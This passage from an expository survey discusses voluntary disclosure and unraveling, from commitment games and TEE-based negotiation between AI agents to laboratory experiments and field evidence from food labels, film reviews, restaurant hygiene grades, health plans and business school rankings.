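With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible gain is 2% of the largest payoff. But the chain is only sure to end once the signal calls for cooperation at two successive levels, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes about 110 levels, but the possible gain rises to 23%. A practical version would have to avoid repeating identical simulations, since the number of calls grows exponentially with depth.

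All of this assumes that each player can inspect the other's device and knows that it governs the other's behaviour. The commitments must also bind, the disclosed information must be verifiable, and the players must have settled on the same plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems then had the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and they presented their model as an ideal standard. An attestation can prove which program ran, but if that program is a neural network, its commitments may be implicit in its parameters, where another agent cannot read them.

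Sharing source code could also reveal an agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy separate from its private information, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed box. The copies can report only what the devices allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

### If strength could be shown alone

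The defender's problem is that an inspection reveals both its strength and its weak point. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), concludes that conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if the defender could prove its strength without showing its weak point. A strong defender would prefer to offer that proof, so the challenger would recognise a defender that offered none as weak.

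The example's payoffs support a slightly weaker conclusion. A strong defender that proves its strength gets an offer of 0.6, exactly what it expects from a war, so it neither gains nor loses by disclosing. Peace and war are therefore both possible in equilibrium. Ali and colleagues studied this kind of situation, in which the receiver uses what it learns to take the whole gain. If the challenger commits to sharing even a little of what peace saves, a strong defender has a reason to disclose.

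Credentials that reveal single fields can therefore solve much of the weak-point problem. The rebooking agent could show its overall score for resisting malicious instructions and hide the field that lists the successful attacks. The receiver would have little reason to find this suspicious, since both safe and unsafe agents would hide where they are vulnerable. But if the agent hid how many attacks succeed, the receiver should assume the number is high, because an agent with a low number would want to show it.

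Putting facts in separate fields doesn't help if the facts are linked. In another example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a village's warriors are somewhere on a mountain and are stronger at higher altitudes. The village can prove any true statement about their position, but proving their strength also narrows down where they are. In the equilibrium they describe, the village stays silent and a fight follows if the warriors' strength is below 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is true of about 62% of positions. For some of these positions, a deal would have been better for both sides. Inspecting a neural network's parameters could pose the same problem if the network has no cleanly separated parts.

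A single proven property can also mislead the receiver. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and who expects a forklift but gets an elephant. The buyer did not know which other properties to ask about. Even a narrow proof can reveal too much, since a rival may benefit just from learning that something is possible.

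### Negotiating inside protected hardware

Stephenson and colleagues propose showing everything, but only inside a TEE. (The name NDAI combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.) Their problem is an inventor who needs an investor. The investor will not pay without seeing the idea, but could use it without paying after seeing it, so the inventor keeps it secret. The proposed negotiation works as follows:

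1. The inventor gives its AI agent the invention, and the investor gives its own agent a maximum budget.
2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both agents accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either agent walks away, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the session.

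Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with investment and 0.4 to the inventor alone. The agents split the extra 0.4 equally, so the inventor receives 0.6 and the investor 0.2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents faithfully serve their owners, the only equilibrium outcome once both sides have opted in is full disclosure and a deal.

Real hardware is not perfectly secure, so they also propose splitting the secret among several TEE providers. Suppose $k$ providers would have to collude to read it, each breach has a probability $p$ of detection, and every colluder pays a penalty $C$ if anyone detects them. Collusion does not pay if the secret is worth at most

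$$\frac{k\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr]}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

With $p = 0.1$, this limit is 0.11 times the penalty for one provider and 1.1 times the penalty for three. An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit would disclose only part of the idea.

The agents can also make mistakes. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one calculation, inventions are worth up to 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. The investor gains on average until payment errors reach 0.6, or 0.4 without a budget limit. These calculations assume that errors don't depend on how complex the invention is, which seems optimistic. They also don't address whether language-model agents understand the protection they are under, which *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) examines.

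For safety evidence, the design should be changed so that the TEE does not release the security report even after a deal, because the hotel's agent needs only a decision about access. Deletion cannot hide that decision. If the hotel knows that its agent accepts only scores of 0.6 or more, a refusal reveals that the sender scored below 0.6.

A trusted TEE would also change what a receiver can infer from an agent's silence. Even a safe agent has a good reason not to give a stranger its security report. If both sides trust the TEE to keep the report secret, that reason disappears, and the receiver can treat a refusal to use the TEE like any other withheld certificate.

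### Evidence that belongs to several parties

A safety test of a finished agent reflects both the developer's model and the operator's tools and settings. If their contract requires both to approve publication, either can block it. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) models a team whose members decide by some procedure whether to disclose their joint result. It finds that teams often disclose only some results, and that the procedure affects how outsiders divide the blame for an undisclosed result.

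A small example shows why unraveling stops. Suppose a joint test gives each of $n$ parties a score for its own part, and the scores are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The test always exists and publication is free, but everyone has to agree. Each party cares only about the receiver's estimate of its own part. If $v$ is that estimate when the parties publish nothing, a party blocks publication whenever its score is below $v$. Each party's estimates must still average 1/2, so

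$$\frac{1}{2} = (1-v)^n\,\frac{1+v}{2} + \bigl[1-(1-v)^n\bigr]\,v, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad (1-v)^{n+1} = 1-2v$$

| Parties that must agree | Estimate for each party after silence | Joint results that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 84% |

The row with three parties fits a product like HubSpot's Breeze, where OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer are each responsible for a part. Unraveling depends on the best member of the silent group leaving it, but here a party with a good score may be unable to leave. If an operator has a score of 0.9 and its developer has 0.1, both get an estimate of 0.38.

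The equation also has the solution $v = 0$, in which the parties always publish because the receiver would otherwise assume that each of them had a score of 0. This equilibrium is fragile. Suppose there are two parties, and each begins to block publication when its own score is very low. In about half of the hidden cases the other party is responsible, so the receiver's estimate for each party rises from 0 to about 0.25. Parties with scores up to 0.25 then want to block publication too, and the estimate rises further, towards 0.38.

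If either party could publish alone, a result would stay hidden only when both scores were below $v$. The receiver would then estimate each hidden score at $v/2$, and unraveling would continue until every result was disclosed. Full disclosure fails when publishing needs everyone's consent because any one party can block it. The parties could fix this without changing the consent rule if each published a signed statement of whether it consents. The receiver would then know who had blocked disclosure, and a party with a middling score would rather consent than be grouped with the worst.

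## Do people read silence correctly in laboratory experiments?

Unraveling requires receivers to lower their estimate of silent senders each time better senders start to disclose. People who play disclosure games for money become suspicious of silence, but usually not suspicious enough. This mistake, *naivety about silence*, is rating a silent sender higher than silent senders deserve on average.

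### The five-grade game with real players

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play almost the same game as in the five-grade example. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired them anonymously and gave the sender in each pair a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, and could guess halves such as 2.5. The sender earned 110 points if the guess was 5, earned 57 if it was 3 and lost 29 if it was 1, whatever the secret number was. The receiver earned 110 points for a correct guess, 90 for a guess that was off by one and 57 for a guess that was off by two.

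The game had three versions. In one, players kept the same role throughout and never found out how a round had ended. In another, they drew a new role at random each round and still never found out how it had ended. In the third, roles also changed, but both players learned the true number and the guess after every round.

In equilibrium, all senders with a 2 or more report it, and receivers guess 1 after silence. In the experiment, senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, 3s just over 80% of the time, 2s 44.5% of the time and 1s 11% of the time. (These figures are from the 2018 working paper. The published paper's appendix gives the same figures for the version with changing roles and no feedback.) Unraveling was therefore incomplete, mainly because senders with a 2 stayed silent more than half the time. A silent sender had a 1 about half the time and a 2 about a third of the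 time, so a receiver who understood this would have guessed between 1.5 and 2.

| Version | Average guess after silence | True average after silence | Gap in first 15 rounds | Gap in last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3. Without feedback, receivers' guesses moved about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average. Jin and colleagues found a similar mistake when they ran the game without feedback with 212 people at another university, where the gap was 0.45. When they used numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.42 after silence and the true average was 2.62, a similar error relative to the scale.

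Senders seem to have understood fairly well how receivers interpreted silence. Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed when no number was reported. In the two versions without feedback, senders answered 2.27 and 2.14 on average, close to what receivers had actually guessed. More than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their own answers, because they reported numbers above that guess and withheld numbers below it. Jin and colleagues conclude that senders who withheld low numbers were right to do so.

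Senders with a 1 clearly gained by staying silent. Without feedback, those who reported the 1 got an average guess of 1.25 or 1.53, depending on the version, while silent senders got about 2.26. The gain is much less clear for senders with a 2. Some receivers guessed too high even when they could see the number, so a reported 2 got an average guess of 2.20 or 2.24, and silence raised that by only 0.04. With feedback, silence led to a guess about a quarter of a point lower than reporting a 2 did. Almost all the profit from receivers' naivety went to the senders with the lowest numbers.

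### Naivety or confusion?

Receivers might guess too high because they misunderstand the game or feel sorry for the sender. Jin and colleagues checked for both by looking at rounds in which the sender reported the number, since both should also affect guesses when the receiver has nothing to infer. In the version with fixed roles, they set aside five of the 57 receivers, who had got most of the reported numbers wrong. They estimate that about 11% of the other receivers' guesses were random and that 3% reflected concern for the sender.

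That is too little to explain the guesses after silence. Random guesses average 3, and the best available guess was 1.5. If 11% of guesses were random and the rest were 1.5, the average would be about 1.7. Counting the five excluded receivers as random guessers raises it to 1.8, still well below the observed 2.24.

The receivers' stated beliefs point to naivety instead. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them how often senders had reported each number. In the versions without feedback, receivers thought senders had reported 27% or 28% of the 2s, when the real figure was 42% or 43%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Someone who thinks many senders with middling numbers stay silent will expect a silent sender's number to be higher. Nobody paid the receivers for accurate answers, but the answers did predict how high they guessed. Oddly, people who had played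 both roles predicted receivers' guesses fairly well but still misjudged what senders did.

Jin and colleagues also used each receiver's guesses to estimate their beliefs after silence, as a mixture of the correct beliefs and the fully naive view that all five numbers are equally likely. Most receivers were close to one extreme or the other, so the average guess combines people who understood silence with people who ignored it. The estimates for the whole group are imprecise because guesses come in half steps, and many different beliefs lead to the same guess. In the fixed-role version, the naive share could be anywhere from 4% to 59%.

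Other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Moderate risk aversion would raise the best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67 if receivers could guess any value. When 57 receivers played one more round for ten times the money, they lost about the same share of their potential earnings to bad guesses. If sympathy for senders had been raising guesses, they should have fallen when no sender's pay was at stake. The 26 people who guessed once more under that condition instead guessed slightly higher, although a difference this small could easily be chance.

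### What receivers learn from feedback

With feedback after every round, the gap almost disappeared by the last 15 rounds, when receivers guessed 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. Receivers learned mainly from their overestimates. After guessing too high, those with feedback lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.4 more than those who had fixed roles and no feedback.

Receivers don't seem to have learned why silence was bad news. Even with feedback, they thought senders had reported 32% of the 2s, when the true share was 50%. In an earlier draft, Jin and colleagues concluded that feedback brings behaviour close to equilibrium without making people less naive about senders' strategies. If that is right, what people learn may not carry over to new situations. Players in a 2018 experiment by Li and Schipper had similar trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers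 to another.

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players in the two versions with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Players could use this to work out the average withheld number. In five further rounds, neither the guesses nor the senders' reporting rates changed significantly.

### Markets with competing buyers

In an early market experiment, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) let sellers decide whether to disclose an item's quality to buyers, who then bid against one another. According to Jin and colleagues, both the quality of the undisclosed items and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled.

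Competition between the buyers may not be the reason. When a seller stays silent, the highest bidder tends to be the buyer with the most optimistic view of the seller, so bidding should, if anything, make silence more profitable. But the winner then loses money on a bad item, which gives them feedback. Jin and colleagues also caution that auctions leave room for other biases.

The unraveling was probably incomplete as well. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) lists this experiment among those in which senders concealed more than theory predicts. It also lists a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, in which several senders competed in a labour market and a computer with a fixed strategy played the receiver. Naive receivers cannot explain the excess silence in that experiment, so some of it must come from the senders.

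King and Wallin in 1991, and Dickhaut and colleagues in 2003, ran asset markets in which the seller might not know the asset's quality. This evidence uncertainty, which Dye modeled, changes which guesses count as naive. If only half of the senders in the five-grade game have a certificate, the correct estimate after silence is 2.57, so a guess of 2.24 would be too suspicious. Jin and colleagues could call that guess naive because their receivers knew that every sender had a number to report.

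### Senders who announce a plan

A sender can also announce in advance what it will disclose. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this with 384 students in a game much like the prosecutor and judge game. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns 2 dollars for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns 2 dollars if the receiver guesses red.

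The sender first announces a plan that sets how likely each message is for each colour. The computer follows the plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. Otherwise, the sender sees the ball and secretly chooses again. In half of the sessions, a message can name either colour, which is cheap talk. In the other half, the sender can only name the true colour or stay silent.

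With verifiable evidence and full commitment, the sender's best plan is to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. When the sender is silent, the ball is then red half the time, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red. With weak commitment, the plan fails because a sender who sees a red ball would rather show it, and unraveling follows. Commitment should therefore reduce the information in verifiable messages. It should increase the information in cheap talk, which conveys none without commitment.

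The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses a perfectly rational receiver would make from the senders' messages. A value of 1 means the messages fully reveal the colour, and 0 means they give no information about it.

| Chance that the computer follows the plan | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Cheap talk: predicted | Cheap talk: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
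| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both kinds of message changed in the predicted direction, but with strong commitment, verifiable messages stayed far more informative than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to senders who announced the plan they would have followed without commitment. About a third of strategies fit this description when the computer followed the plan 80% of the time. With verifiable messages, these senders planned to show red balls and hide blue ones, so receivers could infer a blue ball from silence. With unverifiable messages, they planned to say "red" every time. The experiment cannot show whether they misunderstood commitment or expected receivers to ignore it.

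People can evidently reason about silence when they see the plan behind it. When the computer was certain to follow the plan, receivers were 56 percentage points more likely to guess red after silence if the plan made silence good news than if it made silence bad news. When the computer followed the plan only 20% of the time, the difference was 14 points.

### Choosing which evidence to show

In the experiments so far, the sender had one fact to show or hide. Farina and colleagues gave senders more evidence than they could show, and so could compare hiding with cherry-picking. Their 414 students played 30 rounds in fixed roles. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and each ball in it had a letter:

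| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball or up to three, depending on the session. The receiver, who knew how many balls the sender had, stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when that probability was higher. The next table covers the last 15 rounds. Its last three columns again give correlations with the urn's colour, first in theory, then for a perfectly rational receiver of the real messages, and finally for the real receivers.

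| Balls the sender could show | Share of these that senders showed | Information predicted | Information sent | Information received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Senders who had no choice of balls hid about a third of them. When they had ten or more balls to choose from, they almost always showed as many as they could, because they had better ones to show.

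Giving the sender some choice of what to show can help the receiver. With ten balls, 90% of senders with a red urn have at least three As, compared with 7% of those with a yellow urn, so three As are strong evidence of red. With 50 balls, 89% of senders with a yellow urn also have at least three As, so showing three is almost no evidence of red.

Receivers partly discounted evidence that the sender had selected. When they saw an A, they put the probability of red at 82% if it was the sender's only ball and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. If every sender had shown its best ball, the right answer in the second case would have been 50%. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers' estimates were 10 to 15 points too high after complete silence and 5 to 12 points too high after selected evidence. The two errors were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because receivers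 met it far more often. Receivers did better with evidence that the sender had no chance to select. Farina and colleagues show that both errors can be explained by assuming that some receivers take whatever they see, or don't see, at face value.

Unexpectedly, between 9% and 18% of senders, in the three versions for which the paper gives details, seemed reluctant to mislead. They showed their best balls if the urn was red, but often withheld good balls or showed their worst ones if it was yellow. This lowered their scores. With three balls of ten, they averaged 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who always showed their best. Their behavior also explains why senders with 50 balls sent more information than predicted.

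Because of these senders, a duty to disclose would have done little good in the version with a single ball. When Farina and colleagues simulated one, the correlation between the colour and receivers' guesses stayed at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 if they assumed that receivers would interpret the ball correctly on average once silence was impossible. The duty stops some senders from hiding bad evidence, but it also stops the reluctant ones from withholding good evidence that would mislead. A company whose agent needs a contract may not be as reluctant to mislead.

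In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be especially suspicious of a sender who showed one attribute and hid the other, but receivers were no more sceptical than when there was only one attribute to disclose. An agent that hides one field of its credential might therefore arouse less suspicion than it expects.

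Letting the receiver choose what to check may not help either. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) studied senders who made two claims, only one of which could be verified. Receivers saw the senders' best evidence more often when the sender, rather than the receiver, chose which claim to verify, but they earned about the same in both cases.

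### Why the results differ

Keeping participants in one role probably makes little difference. Jin and colleagues found that without feedback, the guesses of receivers who kept their role did not differ significantly from those of receivers who also played as senders. They did not test fixed roles with feedback. Fréchette and colleagues did, and found close to full disclosure when commitment was weak.

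The number of possible grades is not a good explanation either, because doubling it from five to ten left the error about the same relative to the scale. Fréchette and colleagues used only two colours, and it may have helped that unraveling took a single step. But it seems to matter more whether receivers can tell what the sender wants. In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's experiment, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, and the others sent vague messages. As noted earlier, receivers did worse when the incentives formed a cycle. The players' choices largely fitted a model in which people rule out obviously bad strategies one step at a time and may stop before they reach equilibrium.

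Feedback has the best support, but it has to be clear. After every round, Farina and colleagues told both players the urn's colour, the balls the sender had, the message and the guess, yet receivers were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds. A receiver in the five-grade game who guesses 2.5 and learns that the number was 1 knows the size of the mistake, but one who puts the probability of red at 64% learns very little from a single yellow urn, because the urn would be yellow in more than a third of cases even if 64% were correct. The receiver would need around 100 rounds to tell with any confidence that the right figure was ten points lower.

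The hotel's agent would be in an even worse position. A careless rebooking agent may handle many bookings before it leaks anything, the hotel may not notice the leak, and the hotel gets no feedback on agents it turned away.

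## Has voluntary disclosure been complete in product markets?

Disclosure has not been complete in any product market discussed here, although good sellers usually disclose more often than bad ones. It is harder to determine why some sellers stay silent. A laboratory experimenter knows which number a silent sender is hiding, but a researcher studying a real market needs a measure of quality that covers silent sellers, disclosure costs too low to explain the silence by themselves, and a record of how buyers treated silent sellers. Few markets offer all three.

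| Setting | Can researchers see the quality of silent sellers? | Did they measure buyers' response? | Condition that most likely failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat labels on salad dressing | Yes | Yes, sales | Buyers' inference, perhaps also cost |
| Films withheld from critics | Yes, after release | Yes, box office | Buyers' inference |
| Hygiene cards in Los Angeles | Yes | Yes, revenue | Buyers did not know that the evidence existed |
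| Health plans | No | No | Cost, and too little gain from disclosing |
| Hygiene grades in Maricopa County | Yes | No | Other signals of quality at the top, unclear below |
| Business school rankings | Yes | No | Other signals of quality |
| College admissions tests | For about a fifth of silent applicants | Yes, admissions | Senders' own mistakes |

### Buyers who miss the warning

Nutrition labels were voluntary for most American food until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made them compulsory. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressings before and after the change, using their labels and supermarket scanner data. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had therefore begun but was incomplete, since the unlabeled dressings still varied widely in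 fat content. The fattiest ones lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry a label.

That drop shows that shoppers had thought the fattiest dressings were leaner than they were. It does not prove that shoppers were naive, because even someone who correctly estimates the average fat content of unlabelled dressings will underestimate the fat in the fattiest ones. Manufacturers could have left their leaner dressings unlabelled because shoppers ignored missing labels, because labelling was costly, or because shoppers like the taste of fat. New products may also have contributed to the drop. Amber Waves' *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* (2007) suggests that compulsory labels may work mainly by getting manufacturers to change their recipes.

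Films give a more direct test of buyers' inference. Studios show most films to critics before release but withhold about one in ten, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). Camerer and Lovallo note that the withheld films tend to be below average, so a moviegoer who finds no reviews should expect a worse film. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office. Fans also tended to be disappointed by these films, which fits the idea that some had not taken the missing reviews as a warning.

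An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, estimated the gain at 15% and found none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This supports the explanation, since reviews have usually appeared by the time a film reaches those markets. The same version estimated that moviegoers reason only one or two steps ahead, about as far as people do in laboratory games.

If withholding films from critics is so profitable, studios should do it more often, yet only 7% of the films in the earlier version opened without reviews. That version's explanation is that studios overestimate how suspicious moviegoers are. Senders in the laboratory, however, predicted receivers' guesses quite well. Another possibility is that withholding causes only part of the extra revenue, because studios might do it mainly for films with a loyal audience that would come whatever the critics wrote. Brown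 and colleagues acknowledge that such selection may affect their results, and the fact that studios withhold so few films is a reason to take it seriously.

### A missing card with an innocent explanation

Diners in Los Angeles County seem to have misjudged restaurants that didn't display their hygiene grades, but for a different reason. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and from January 1998 the county gave every restaurant a grade card at its next inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Each city in the county decided whether and when to require restaurants to display their cards, and until then restaurants could choose. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used the different dates to compare mandatory and voluntary display.

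Hygiene scores rose by 4.40 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. The voluntary rule achieved about three quarters of the improvement, which would be consistent with nearly complete unraveling, but the effects on revenue suggest that unraveling was less complete. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and by 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Under voluntary display, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and the results for those with a B or C were not significantly different. Diners apparently did little to punish restaurants that could have hidden a poor grade.

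Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to believe that every graded restaurant had to display its card. A diner who saw no card could then assume that the inspector had not come yet. Dye described this kind of uncertainty about whether a seller has evidence. The assumption was reasonable in early 1998, because most restaurants had no card, but diners were wrong to keep making it in cities where restaurants could choose not to display their cards.

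The similar hygiene scores are weak evidence for unraveling. Most cities adopted the compulsory rule within a year, so restaurants under the voluntary rule may have cleaned up in anticipation. Inspectors also became more lenient, judging by the number of restaurants that scored exactly 90. The data show which rule applied to each restaurant, but not which restaurants chose to display their cards. Jin and Leslie warn against treating the result as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

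### Health plans with many rivals

Cost is a more plausible explanation for non-disclosure among health maintenance organisations (HMOs), American health plans that usually pay only for care from their own network of doctors. An independent agency began accrediting them in 1991 and published every decision, including refusals. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) reports that 36% of plans had applied by the end of 1998. The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000.

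The agency also ran a second scheme that charged plans nothing. It published standard statistics, such as how many women had been screened for breast cancer, and the results of a customer survey. Only about 30% of plans took part each year. To take part, a plan had to collect the figures from its doctors. Plans that worked closely with groups of doctors were more likely to take part than those with many independent doctors, which suggests that collecting the data discouraged some plans.

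Plans with more competitors were less likely to disclose, with each additional rival associated with a 10% lower chance that a plan would apply for accreditation. Areas with many plans tended to get their first applicant early, but were less likely to end up with every plan applying. Jin's explanation is that plans used accreditation to stand out, which became harder as more of their rivals were accredited. Other research suggested that customers (the receivers in the theory) responded to accreditation and overall ratings but not to detailed measures, so an accredited plan could gain little by being slightly better than another.

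Unlike the rivals in Milgrom and Roberts's model, competing health plans could not supply the missing information, because a plan cannot apply for accreditation on another's behalf. Jin also cautions that her result is a correlation, since plans inclined to disclose may prefer to enter markets with few rivals. Her data contain no quality measure for the plans that did not disclose, so they cannot show whether those plans were worse.

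*Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* (2010) found that unraveling was important but incomplete, and that plans were less likely to disclose in markets with high-risk customers. A good plan may not want customers to know how good it is, because people who expect to be ill have the most reason to look for good care and cost an insurer the most. This breaks the assumption that every sender wants a higher estimate of its quality. An AI agent could be in a similar position if proof of safety brought it mostly the riskiest work at the same price.

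### When the best stay silent

All these explanations, except perhaps the last, still predict that better sellers disclose at least as often as worse ones. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, did not quite behave that way. Since October 2011, county inspectors have arrived unannounced and asked the manager, before starting, whether the restaurant wants a letter grade on the county's website. If the manager declines, the website lists the restaurant as "not participating" but still publishes the full list of violations and the chart for converting them into a grade. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) could therefore work out the grades of restaurants that declined.

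Managers agreed to a grade in 58% of inspections, and almost half of the ungraded restaurants would have received an A. The next table uses each restaurant's latest inspection.

| Result | Restaurants that agreed to a posted grade |
|---|---|
| A, no violations | 60% |
| A, one to three minor violations | 67% |
| B, better half | 47% |
| B, worse half | 42% |
| C or D, better half | 30% |
| C or D, worse half | 23% |

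Better restaurants were more likely to post, except that spotless ones were less likely to do so than those with minor violations. A possible reason is *countersignalling*, in which the best senders stay silent because they expect other evidence to show their quality. Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To described it in 2002.

Suppose an agent's safety grade is equally likely to be 5, 3 or 1, and its payoff is again the receiver's estimate of that grade. An agent with a 5 or a 3 can show a certificate that proves only that its grade is at least 3. After the agent decides whether to show it, the receiver hears from one of the agent's past customers. This reference is always good for a 5, always bad for a 1, and good 40% of the time for a 3.

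In one equilibrium, only agents with a 3 show the certificate. The receiver then gives a 3 to anyone who shows it, a 5 to a silent agent with a good reference and a 1 to a silent agent with a bad one. An agent with a 5 gains by staying silent and takes no risk, because its reference is sure to be good. If an agent with a 3 copied it, the average payoff would be

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.6,$$

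which is less than the 3 it gets by showing the certificate. The agent with a 3 cannot afford to look modest, because a bad reference would make it look like a 1.

| Agent's grade | Average payoff if only 3s show the certificate | Average payoff if 5s and 3s both show it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.43 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is also an equilibrium, provided the receiver would assume that a silent agent with a good reference has a 3. But that belief is hard to defend, because if the receiver assumed a 5 instead, an agent with a 5 would gain by going silent, while an agent with a 3 would still lose by doing so.

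Countersignalling depends on coarse evidence. If the certificate stated the exact grade, an agent with a 5 could show it and could do no better by staying silent. The second signal, the reference, also has to be risky enough to deter the middle type from staying silent. With these numbers, an agent with a 3 would start to stay silent too if its chance of a good reference rose above one half.

In Maricopa, an A is coarse because it covers both spotless restaurants and those with up to three minor violations. Bederson and colleagues used reviews on Yelp, a customer review website, as the second signal. Among A restaurants on Yelp, 46% of the silent ones had more than 60 reviews, compared with 22.5% of those that posted their grade. Similarly, 67% of the silent ones had at least four stars out of five, compared with 49% of those that posted. Among B restaurants, the two groups were similar on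 Yelp.

Fear of a bad result does not explain the pattern. Managers had to commit to posting the grade before the inspection, so a cautious manager might well decline. But the restaurants that got an A without having agreed to post had, if anything, slightly steadier records than those that posted. Restaurants that had already posted an A were also more likely than others to post again, even though this put their A at risk.

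It is harder to rule out that popular restaurants did not need a card. Bederson and colleagues argue that popular B restaurants would then have stayed silent more often as well, which they mostly did not. The study has no evidence from diners, which would settle the question because countersignalling requires diners to think better of a well-reviewed restaurant when it stays silent. Countersignalling also explains only the seven-point gap at the top. A third of the A restaurants with minor violations stayed silent too, as did more than half of the Bs. Disclosure was free, but silence was the default and the manager was not always on site, so many restaurants may never have got round to disclosing.

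### Business schools and their rankings

Business schools show a larger gap between the best and the rest. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, looked at the main web pages of 240 American schools in spring 2012 and found that 65% mentioned a ranking. The table uses their regression results and groups schools by *U.S. News & World Report* rank. Its last column refers to accreditation by the AACSB, a business school association. Almost every school in the sample had this accreditation.

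| Place in *U.S. News* | Mentions any ranking | Mentions accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 0% |
| 11 to 25 | 40% | 7% |
| 26 to 50 | 88% | 21% |
| 51 to 75 | 76% | 35% |
| 76 to 116 | 67% | 64% |
| Not ranked overall | 66% | 78% |

Accreditation fits the theory of countersignalling well. It is a pass-or-fail certificate that the best schools share with nearly everyone else, so mentioning it might suggest that a school has nothing better to show. Rankings fit less well because they are finely graded, and a school in third place could say so. But publications rank schools differently. Five of them put 15 different schools in their top tens in total, so a place in a top ten is a coarser signal than it seems.

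A simpler explanation is that applicants already know the famous schools and can look up the rankings elsewhere. A school with 2.7 times as many mentions in the *New York Times* was about 4 percentage points less likely to disclose a ranking. (Luca and Smith attribute this drop to a 1% increase in mentions, but their regression uses the logarithm of the count.) This is consistent with both explanations, and again there are no data on how applicants responded when a school left out its ranking. Poets&Quants' *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be a Losing Strategy for Business Schools* (2026) describes new research on 13 evaluations of business schools, which suggests that any one of them matters less than the schools' leaders fear.

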